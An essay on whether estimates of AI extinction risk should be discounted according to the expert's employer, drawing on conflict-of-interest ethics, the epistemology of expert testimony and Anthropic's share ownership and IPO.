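# Whether to discount AI risk estimates according to where the expert works

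## Whose AI risk estimates are in question, and why their employers matter

Most people who put numbers on the danger from advanced AI work for companies that build it, groups that study or campaign on its safety, or universities. Each kind of employer may attract people who already lean one way, and may reward them for leaning further. Governments, foundations and forecasting projects use these estimates anyway because they have little else, so they must decide whether to give an estimate more or less weight because of where the expert works.

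An official who gathered opinions in September 2026 on whether AI will kill everyone could have found very different answers. Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He leads the alignment team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants AI development shut down, once told a reporter that the chance was 99.5%, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile. Gary Marcus, an academic and a critic of AI hype, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans.

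An official who disregards Hubinger's estimate because Anthropic was about to sell shares has no obvious reason to keep Yudkowsky's or Marcus's. Yudkowsky's institute depends on donations, and Marcus's public standing depends partly on his skepticism of the industry.

### What counts as a risk estimate

A risk estimate is a stated probability that AI will cause a defined harm by a given date. Hubinger's figure is one because it gives the probability that AI will kill all humans within ten years. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him rating the risk from present models as low and worrying instead about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

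Many well-known estimates don't specify a date or a particular harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" when an interviewer asked for his number, as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. Researchers call such a number a p(doom), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" means extinction to some of them and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, mocks the phrase in his title, which he took from an Anthropic researcher, by asking what could be similarly bad. He prefers to treat risk as a product, R = H × E × V, where H is the hazard, E is what is exposed to it and V is how vulnerable that is. Two experts who agree on all three terms for every scenario can still give different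 numbers if one counts only extinction, and it would be a mistake to attribute that gap to their employers.

### Why nobody can score the estimates in time

Weather forecasters earn trust through their record, for example when it rains on about a tenth of the days for which they forecast a 10% chance of rain. Nobody can build such a record for predicting extinction, because it happens at most once.

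Waiting to see what happens gives only limited help in judging these estimates. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 1%, and the ten years pass safely. An observer who trusted both equally at the start should now favor the second only slightly, by about 52 to 48, because the first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99%. If extinction had happened, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Survival would be strong evidence against a 99.5% forecast of extinction, but only if the forecaster had given a date. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, without claiming precision, and expects the basic disagreements to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

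AI risk estimates have no track record or agreed method behind them, so people judge them mostly by the speaker's standing. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that the public must "trust the source, not the method", and she dismisses the numbers altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, concedes much of this. He puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20% but has also called such figures wild guesses. When Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist says it, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something very serious might really happen. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the exchange in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Huang's scepticism also comes with an affiliation, since his company sells the chips that AI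 runs on.

Shendruk is right that the evidence is thin, but the official still has to decide what to do, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a view of the risk. A more transparent method would reduce the reliance on reputation. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, classifies the ways humanity might survive advanced AI and uses that classification to make rough estimates of p(doom). A reader can dispute one step of such an argument without knowing who wrote it, though someone still has to judge the probabilities.

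### What an employer can reveal

An expert's affiliation is any organisation that employs or funds them, or in which they hold a financial stake. One person may have several. Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, both frontier labs (companies that build the most capable general AI models), then became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and has since moved to an organisation called Resolution. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sorted 111 experts into safety researchers, academics and industry staff by asking about their current work. A survey needs a rule of this kind, but this one would leave out Irving's years at the labs.

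An expert's affiliation matters for three separate reasons, which people often run together under the word "bias".

A selection effect is a difference between groups that arises because people with certain views join, stay or are hired. Departures are the easiest to see. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) lists several that he counts as safety-motivated: Hinton's from Google, Jan Leike's and Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's and Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic in 2026. If a lab has ten researchers, five who put the risk at 20% and five who put it at 2%, their average estimate is 11%. If three of the worried five resign, the average among the rest drops to about 7%, though nobody has changed their mind or misreported their view. Real labs have not lost their worried staff on this scale. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of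 frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

An incentive effect is a change in what a person believes or says caused by what they stand to gain or lose. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says researchers there worry privately about catastrophe but stay cautious in public, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). If he is right, their public statements understate their beliefs. In the imaginary lab, the survey would also show an average of 7% if all ten researchers stayed and cut their stated figures by about a third.

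Experts outside the labs also have incentives that could bias their estimates, and money is only one of them. MIRI (2025) told donors that it had moved from technical research to raising the alarm about superintelligence, and asked them for $6 million. Its staff most likely believe what they say, but they would lose their mission if they concluded that the danger was small. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026), an academic mathematician with no shares to protect, describes a pull towards low estimates. He had resisted thinking about the subject because a high estimate might force moral responsibilities on him that he would rather avoid.

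AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* gives reasons to expect insiders to have an information advantage, meaning relevant knowledge that outsiders lack. Developers often understand the technology best, may see the newest systems and the industry's inner workings, and often make the decisions that drive the industry. When Hubinger writes that AI self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic had thought, he draws on work that outsiders only partly see. But the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, deny that people who forecast extinction have any special evidence. Even someone who knows exactly how a model was trained can have little idea whether civilisation would survive its successors.

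Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior employees at AI developers were, the more concerned they tended to be. All three explanations could account for this. Senior people may know more, worried people may stay longer or win promotion at a company that advertises its concern for safety, or senior people may gain more when the public believes that their product is immensely powerful.

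The right response depends on which explanation holds. If it is selection, the remedy in the imaginary lab is to ask the three people who left as well. Altering the answers of the seven who stayed would add an error. If it is incentives, the remedy is to ask people anonymously or adjust their answers. If it is an information advantage, their answers should get more weight. All three can apply to the same person at once, and a user who discounts Hubinger's estimate because of his employer's interests also discounts his knowledge.

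### Conflict of interest

Medicine faced this problem earlier, because the researchers who know a new treatment best often work with the company that makes it. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) provides the standard terms. It defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*).

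The primary interest is what the professional is there to serve, such as patients' welfare or the integrity of research. For someone giving a risk estimate, it is accuracy. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues. The committee regards most of them as legitimate within limits. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but the committee says money does not necessarily corrupt more than the other interests.

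A conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest has any effect, so identifying one is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Hubinger has a conflict even if he would have given the same 10% estimate with no employer. So does a campaigner whose salary comes from alarmed donors, or a professor with a grant or a public position to defend.

Experts often reply that others should judge their work and ignore their interests. The committee answers that most people affected by a decision cannot judge it, and that those who can may be unable to do so "until after the damage has occurred". This is truer of extinction forecasts than of most of medicine. The committee also considers a conflict more severe when the secondary interest is larger, the relationship is closer, the professional has more discretion or the possible harm reaches further, and less severe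 when the professional is more accountable. An expert who gives a p(doom) has almost complete discretion because there is no agreed method for estimating it, and almost no accountability because there is no outcome to check the estimate against.

### Four ways to respond

Discounting means adjusting for an estimate's source, and it takes two forms that people easily confuse. Down-weighting gives an estimate less weight in an average without changing its value. Bias correction raises or lowers the estimate to offset the distortion its source is thought to introduce. Analysts usually make this correction in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which keeps the corrected probability between 0 and 1.

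Users can adjust for an expert's employer by giving the estimate less weight or by correcting it for bias, and these adjustments can move the average in opposite directions. Suppose a lab employee puts the risk at 12% and a professor puts it at 4%, for a plain average of 8%. A user who gives the employee half the professor's weight gets 6.7%. A user who thinks the employee's job leads to understatement, and so raises the 12% to 20%, gets 12%.

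Correcting for bias therefore requires knowing its direction, and observers disagree about Anthropic's. Coxon describes staff who understate their fears. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses the company of fear-mongering to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the share sale. Anthropic has since gone public, and Kennedy (2026) remarks in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that its new investors were warned. Incentives are less able to explain a statement against interest, meaning a claim that would hurt the speaker if believed. Coxon's warning comes close to meeting that definition.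 He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, and he argues that he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. But he gained an audience of more than 100 million, and the committee lists recognition as a secondary interest.

Neither disclosure nor recusal adjusts the expert's estimate. With disclosure, readers learn about the affiliation and decide for themselves what to do about it. The National Academies chapter calls disclosure usually necessary but insufficient. Recusal keeps a person with a conflict of interest out of a particular judgment or vote, which removes the distortion completely but also loses the person's knowledge.

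### Who uses the numbers, and how they can go wrong

A forecast aggregator combines many estimates into one. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including AI experts and superforecasters (generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments), and published a median for each group. An aggregator has to choose whom to invite and how much weight to give each answer. If most participants work for one kind of employer, the combined estimate will mostly reflect their views, and reducing the weight of all their answers equally would change little.

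A policymaker usually needs to know only whether the risk is large enough to justify some action. Hinton compares it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Most people would also refuse the car at 2%, so correcting an estimate from 10% to 2% may not change a policymaker's choice. The opinions that reach policymakers are also a poor sample. Coxon's post drew over 100 million views and Sharma's similar warning about a million, but Lichtenberg does not accept that gap as evidence that Coxon is more credible. People who dismiss warnings have affiliations too. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction to Coxon a "doom loop" while his department was fighting Anthropic in court.

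For a funder, the value of a project that reduces extinction risk usually depends on how large the risk is. Gowers reckons that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. But few projects promise a fixed reduction. If a project removes one hundredth of whatever risk exists, it saves about eight million expected lives when the risk is 10% and about 800,000 when the risk is 1%. A funder whose risk estimate is wrong by a factor of ten would therefore misjudge the value of the grant by the same factor.

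All three users can err by trusting distorted numbers or by ignoring the people who know most. The second mistake is harder to notice, because an expert who was never consulted produces no forecast to check. The Institute of Medicine committee took both dangers seriously. It would sometimes let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial of it, because the trial might be less safe without that scientist.

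Few AI experts of comparable standing have no ties to AI companies. A panel that barred everyone who had ever worked for a frontier lab would lose Hubinger, Irving, Hinton and Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano long expected AI to advance gradually and safely. Recent progress has led him to see a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, a change of mind he announced as he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

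## Deciding whether the expert's employer is relevant

An expert's employer matters when the expert offers an estimate without an argument that others can check. If Hubinger offers only a number, the user has to decide how far to trust him, and his employer is part of the evidence. Where he works doesn't make an argument that anyone can check better or worse.

### The case for ignoring the employer

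A suspicious user could commit two fallacies. A circumstantial ad hominem is rejecting an argument because of the arguer's circumstances, usually because the arguer would gain if people believed it. The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its source and ignoring the evidence for it. Someone commits both by concluding that the Anthropic researcher's argument about self-improving AI must be wrong because the company was about to sell shares. The argument may well be wrong, but the user would have to examine its steps to find the error.

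*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a garden sprinkler to explain a precise version of the same idea from probability theory. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. If they know that the sprinkler is on, they should put it at 90% whether or not they know it is night, because night affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler, which is therefore said to "screen off" the night.

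Yudkowsky thinks expert opinion works the same way. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist. A listener who already has the arguments no longer needs the sign:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent make equally good technical arguments about rocks, and their references check out, they deserve almost equal belief. The expert's employer is then irrelevant too, because it can affect only what the expert believes and says, and the listener no longer relies on either.

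### Why a bare probability is different

A probability given without an argument is testimony, so the listener must accept, reject or discount it based on who said it. Hubinger's 10% rests partly on what he has seen inside Anthropic and partly on judgments he might struggle to put into words.

Yudkowsky would mostly disregard authority only when the listener understands the argument and the arguer has given all the support there is. A number like this cannot meet those conditions. Even when they are met, he concedes that authority should count a little, because a good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence and it may take thirty years of experience to judge how strong an inference is. One of the first commenters on his essay added that people's stated arguments are often only a small part of what convinced them.

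A published argument about AI risk, even a long and careful one, can show how AI might escape human control and why the usual safeguards might fail, but it rarely shows that the probability is 10% instead of 3% or 30%. The expert uses judgment to choose the number. Yudkowsky has published far more argument than most people in the debate, yet a reader persuaded by all of it could still estimate the risk at 60%. To accept his estimate of 99.5%, that reader would have to trust his judgment.

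### What an outsider can go on

Someone who cannot check the experts' reasoning can still compare the experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical study of how laypeople can choose between specialists who disagree, lists five kinds of evidence:

- The arguments the experts present. A novice often cannot judge the technical claims, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing. Goldman warns that a polished debater can look better informed than they are.
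- Agreement from other experts.
- Other experts' appraisals of them, including degrees and professional credentials. Hinton's Nobel Prize is strong evidence that he understands neural networks and much weaker evidence that he can forecast extinction.
- Their interests and biases.
- Their track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know who was right. Extinction forecasts never become checkable in this way, though the same experts' predictions about AI progress do.

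An expert's employer is relevant to the item on this list about interests, and it also helps a user decide how much weight to give agreement among experts. Suppose a user thinks the risk is equally likely to be high or low, and that each expert is twice as likely to call it high if it is high than if it is low. One expert who calls it high moves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second expert who reached the same view independently moves them to 4 to 1, or 80%. But Goldman shows that the second opinion adds nothing if the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. The odds would then stay at 2 to 1, even with a hundred more experts who followed the first in the same way.

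Researchers at one lab read the same internal documents and discuss AI risk with each other, so estimates from ten of them should count for more than one independent estimate but less than ten. Similar overlap exists among MIRI's staff, and between a professor and the professor's former students. Anyone using the estimates should account for this overlap even when none of the experts has anything to gain.

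Goldman treats it as common sense that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, the other deserves more trust. Interests can also bias honest experts. He cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may have chosen to fund studies of their most promising drugs. But it gives a reader who knows nothing else a reason to be warier of a favorable study if a drug company sponsored it.

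Comparing interests is less useful for choosing between two experts when both have them, as Hubinger and Yudkowsky do. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders can hardly detect it. Researchers competing for money and recognition may get used to overstating their evidence, and then their agreement is no check on the exaggeration. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, points to evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so expertise doesn't offer much protection.

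### When the cause of a belief should lower confidence

An AI researcher may realise that they would hold a different view had they taken a different job. Philosophers call a cause like the job an irrelevant influence, meaning something that affected a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. The standard example in *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

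One response is that Cohen's reasons are good or bad regardless of where he studied, and if they are good, he was lucky. Vavova objects that by this standard people could ignore even the news that someone had hypnotised them into a belief. But they cannot give up every belief that has an irrelevant cause, because they would have almost none left.

She uses an imaginary experiment to find a middle position. You read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and find it convincing. The experimenters then reveal that they showed half the participants subliminal cues that made them misread the data, and they won't tell you which half you were in. You can't argue that you must have been in the unaffected half because pet therapy works and you believe it works, since that belief is what is in doubt. You should become less confident, because there is now a 50% chance that something distorted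 your judgment. Before the experimenters told you about the cues, this was only a bare possibility, as it is for any belief.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have "good independent reason" to think they are mistaken, meaning a reason that does not depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Her principle is about a person's own beliefs, but a user who adopts an expert's estimate also takes on the expert's chance of error.

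The principle rules out a common way of discounting AI experts. A user who is sure that extinction is very unlikely may decide that Anthropic must have warped Hubinger's judgment, because his number is so high. A user who expects extinction may decide that chip sales must have warped Huang's, because he is so dismissive. Both are using their own view of the risk to decide whose view to trust. Users would have an independent reason to discount estimates if researchers' numbers moved after they changed jobs without learning anything new, or if staff gave different numbers when they could answer anonymously.

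In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) doubts that irrelevant influences are a problem separate from disagreement. As Vavova describes his view, Cohen should worry only because equally capable people disagree with him. She answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree but the belief would still be suspect. If White is right, someone using risk estimates should look for disagreement among well-informed people and treat the employer as a clue to where it lies. On Vavova's view, estimates from a lab or a campaign group may be suspect even when all its staff agree.

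White and Vavova both reject the demand that people independently prove their own reliability. White fears that it would lead to doubting everything. By the same reasoning, a user needs some positive reason to suspect an expert, and the expert does not have to prove that an employer had no effect.

The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. In White's example, a man believes that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Silva (2016) adds that learning where a belief came from can strengthen it, as when the fact itself turns out to have caused the belief. "He only thinks that because he works at Anthropic" could mean that Hubinger absorbed his colleagues' opinions, or that he watched the models improve.

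Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, so the split between their students suggested that something other than evidence had shaped their views. The comparison doesn't hold for a frontier lab and a university, because they differ in how well their staff can learn what the newest models can do. If their staff give different estimates, the gap may come from knowledge, and the user needs further evidence before blaming either employer.

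Often the user's suspicion will be too weak to justify discounting the estimate. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they give a person reason to address the worry without giving up the belief. A forecast aggregator in that position could leave the expert's number unchanged and ask for the reasoning behind it, or find someone with no stake to estimate the same thing.

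### Sound arguments from a skewed collection

A user can check every argument they hear and still reach the wrong conclusion if they are more likely to hear the arguments on one side. This can happen without anyone arranging it. People who find AI risk plausible may spend years developing the case for it, while people who think it absurd after an hour's reading usually go and work on something else. The user then compares polished arguments with hasty objections. Religious apologists benefit from a similar imbalance, because far more people work full time on defending a faith than on refuting it. The imbalance also weakens Goldman's advice to notice who answers every objection.

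Hearing only some of the arguments can change an estimate a lot. If there are twelve independent considerations about extinction, six that each double the odds and six that each halve them, someone who starts at 5% and learns all twelve should end at 5%. Someone who hears five of the worrying ones and one of the reassuring ones will end at about 46%. With the proportions reversed, the same person will end at about 0.3%. Every consideration is sound in both cases, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Knowing an expert's arguments makes the expert's identity irrelevant only if the listener also knows the arguments that the expert left out or never found.

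Something like this seems to have happened with the idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a very short time. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been highly confident of a fast takeoff, because its supporters had not yet dealt with many of the possible arguments for a slow one. When others later published such arguments, a number of readers became much more sympathetic to a slow takeoff.

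A community can also share a habit of thought that makes weak steps in an argument look sound. Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, guesses that people in the field tend to treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited. For example, they count a pause in AI development that can't last forever as no delay, and call a regulation worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project. Grace says this guess is weak and may well be unfair. If she is right, colleagues who review one another's work would probably miss the error because they make it too.

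People with high estimates can fairly reply that the debate is decades old and both sides have had time to search, so an undiscovered argument is less likely to be decisive now than it was at the start. They also face pressure in the other direction from the wider public, to whom the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. It is hard to say how far this offsets the skew. A funder who wants to know could pay capable skeptics to work on their case for as long as safety groups have worked on theirs, since discounting the existing arguments would not produce the missing ones.

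### Which financial ties matter

Scientists and policymakers have had the same dispute over research that companies pay for. Some want to judge studies on their scientific quality alone. Elliott (2014), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*, finds a proposal to do this likely to be ineffective or impractical in many cases. A reader often cannot tell from a finished study whether a sponsor influenced it. Elliott recommends working out which funding conditions are the most worrying, rather than treating all funding as equally suspect.

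Research ethicists ask five things about a financial tie: how much the sponsor or researcher stands to gain from a particular result, whether an accurate result serves their interests, whether they have slanted research before, how easily they could slant this study, and whether anyone oversees it. Depending on the answers, the tie may reduce a study's credibility, leave it unchanged or even increase it. An insurer that would lose money by setting its prices too high or too low has a large financial stake in getting an accurate risk estimate.

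The answers to the first three questions vary between AI experts. A researcher with unvested shares has more at stake than one on a fixed salary, and a forecasting group that depends on its reputation for accuracy has better incentives than a lab's publicity office or a campaign's fundraisers. The answers to the last two hardly vary, because anyone who gives a p(doom) has the same wide discretion and lack of oversight, whether they work at a lab, a charity or a university.

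### How much of the estimate can the user check?

The expert's employer is relevant to the part of an estimate that the user has to take on trust. Breaking the estimate into steps helps identify that part. Suppose an expert reaches 10% by multiplying three probabilities: 80% that AI far more capable than people arrives by a given date, 50% that it would then pursue aims that conflict with human survival, and 25% that it would succeed in killing everyone. The user compares the first figure with other forecasts, reads the experiments behind the second, and accepts both. The third is the expert's hunch. If sensible people could put it anywhere from 5% to 50%, the whole estimate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. The employer is relevant to judging where in that range the answer falls, but the user can ignore it for the first two figures.

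| What the user has | What the user must take on trust | Is the employer relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| A number alone | All of it | Yes |
| A number with reasons the user can partly follow | The steps the user cannot judge | Yes, for those steps |
| A full argument the user can check | That no important counterargument is missing | As a hint about what to look for |
| A full argument and an equally well-developed case against it | Very little | Barely |

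Users will be tempted to place themselves too far down this table. A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* observes that popular cranks often beat experts in debate because audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. A user who cannot say what would disprove a step in the argument has probably not checked it, and should ask a specialist with no stake in the answer.

Even when the employer is relevant, the user has to work out whether it raised or lowered the estimate. As Vavova points out, nobody can correct for an influence without knowing what effect it had.

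For the three experts an official might have consulted in September 2026, the test gives different results from judging them by reputation. Hubinger's figure is mostly testimony, so his job at Anthropic is relevant, both as a source of knowledge and as a possible source of bias. Anyone can read and assess Yudkowsky's arguments, and MIRI's need for donations has no bearing on whether they are sound, though it is relevant to the confidence he expresses beyond what they support. The official can test Marcus's claim to know of no realistic extinction scenario by putting the best available scenarios to him and seeing how he answers, without asking who benefits from the claim.

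## Working out which way each affiliation pushes

People can invent a reason for almost any bias once they know which way an estimate points. If safety researchers give high numbers, a critic can say that their jobs depend on the danger, but the same critic could explain low numbers by saying that the researchers wanted politicians to take them seriously. Anyone who plans to correct for an expert's employer should list the pressures in both directions before looking at the estimates, and then assess the evidence for each.

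### Why lab employees might understate the risk

People worried about AI often refuse to join a lab, which lowers the average risk estimate among its staff just as departures do. Anthropic may be an exception, because a company that advertises its concern for safety attracts worried people who hope to make AI less dangerous from the inside. Its staff could be more worried than AI researchers in general even after Coxon and others have left.

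Employees who stay have reasons to be careful in public. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that technology companies generally make their scientists sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and get approval before they publish. They say, for example, that Google fired Timnit Gebru for refusing to retract published work on the problems of large language models. A researcher who embarrasses the company in one interview may also not be allowed to give another. These rules restrict what people say under their own names, but should have much less effect on what they believe or what they write in an anonymous survey.

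People who want promotion have a reason to agree with their managers, so the direction of this pressure depends on what the managers think. It would raise estimates at Anthropic, whose chief executive warns about catastrophe, and lower them at the AI company headed by Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried.

Few people want to believe that their own work endangers everyone. An AI lab employee can avoid that belief by deciding that the risk is small, or by deciding that someone will build dangerous AI anyway and that their own lab will handle it better than its rivals would. The second view requires them to think the danger from those rivals is large. The wish to see one's work as good therefore lowers estimates of the risk from one's own lab but has no clear effect on estimates of the total risk, which is all that most surveys ask about.

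### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic disclosed its founders' stakes on October 26, 2026, in the filing that US companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the $83 a share that Anthropic charged in November, each stake was worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the price would cost each founder about $2 billion.

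Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but they would still have a large financial conflict of interest. A founder who honours the pledge in full would keep about $4 billion, and would lose about $400 million if the price fell by a tenth. The founders could also withdraw their pledges, which Anthropic describes in the filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They also have power to protect. Together they control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast that vote (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

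A pledge to donate shares also leaves the incentive largely intact for anyone who cares what the money will do. About half of Anthropic's employees have joined its share donation program. The company matches each pledged share with three more for longer-serving staff and one more for newer staff. If a longer-serving employee pledges shares worth $1 million, their chosen charities should receive $4 million in stock. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost the charities $400,000, whereas the employee would have lost $100,000 by keeping the shares. An employee who wants to end poverty may therefore care more about the share price after pledging than before.

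Most employees can't act on bad news by selling. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares.

All this shows that the stakes are large, but which way they push depends on whether talk of extinction raises or lowers the share price. The filing offers a clue, because it was written for the investors Anthropic most wanted to impress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who is himself very worried about AI, reads the filing closely and finds that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". It did tell investors that it planned to use AI to build better AI. Apparently Anthropic's managers thought that talk of powerful AI would attract buyers and talk of extinction would not. The clue isn't conclusive,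 because lawyers shape these documents and investors had already heard the warnings elsewhere, but it suggests that owning shares leads people to present the risk as lower when they address investors.

### The charge that labs exaggerate

Many critics think the labs' interests push the other way. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks's theory is that Anthropic frightens the government into imposing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which drives out startups and makers of freely available models. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called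 the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, and this time Dario Amodei answered at length. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises the exchange. Amodei said that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. If that is accurate, those rules would not drive out small rivals in the way Sacks's theory predicts. The theory could still hold for a rival just above the threshold, which would face the same rules as Anthropic with less money to meet them. Kahn concedes that large companies usually find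 compliance easier, but notes that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

Other critics accuse the labs of nearly the opposite. Mulgan (2026) argues in *The AI distraction machine* that technology leaders promote work on the safety of AI models mostly as an alternative to legislation. He says they have to tell investors that AI will transform the world, and then need to stop the public from concluding that private companies shouldn't control it. Ahmadzai (2026) thinks, in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, that corporations are orchestrating a panic to get regulation that protects the powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

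These critics cannot all be right about the main motive. Sacks thinks the labs talk about danger to get regulation, Mulgan thinks they do it to avoid regulation, and Trent thinks the warnings sell the product. Yet the investor Gavin Baker, who appeared with Sacks on the podcast that set off the August argument, complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder. The warnings could conceivably help Anthropic while hurting the rest of the industry, but that claim needs evidence of both effects.

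Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the fullest rebuttal. He has an affiliation too: he wrote a well-known AI forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI. Alexander's best argument is that a plan to sell shares in 2026 can't have caused statements Amodei made years earlier. Amodei was already discussing the danger from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he talked on a podcast about getting rival developers to cooperate on safety. But Anthropic's interests might still affect how often he repeats the warning and how he phrases it. Alexander also says that experts without company ties are just as worried, though one of the experts he counts, Hinton, worked at Google until 2023.

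The events of September 2026 fit the regulatory capture theory badly. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress at the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown might have protected its lead. But Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies a slowdown would have kept behind, endorsed the essay within hours. They may have been sincere, or may have expected a slowdown to protect all the large companies from newcomers. According to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, President Trump, whose government would have had to write favourable rules, called the idea a "sick conspiracy" two days later.

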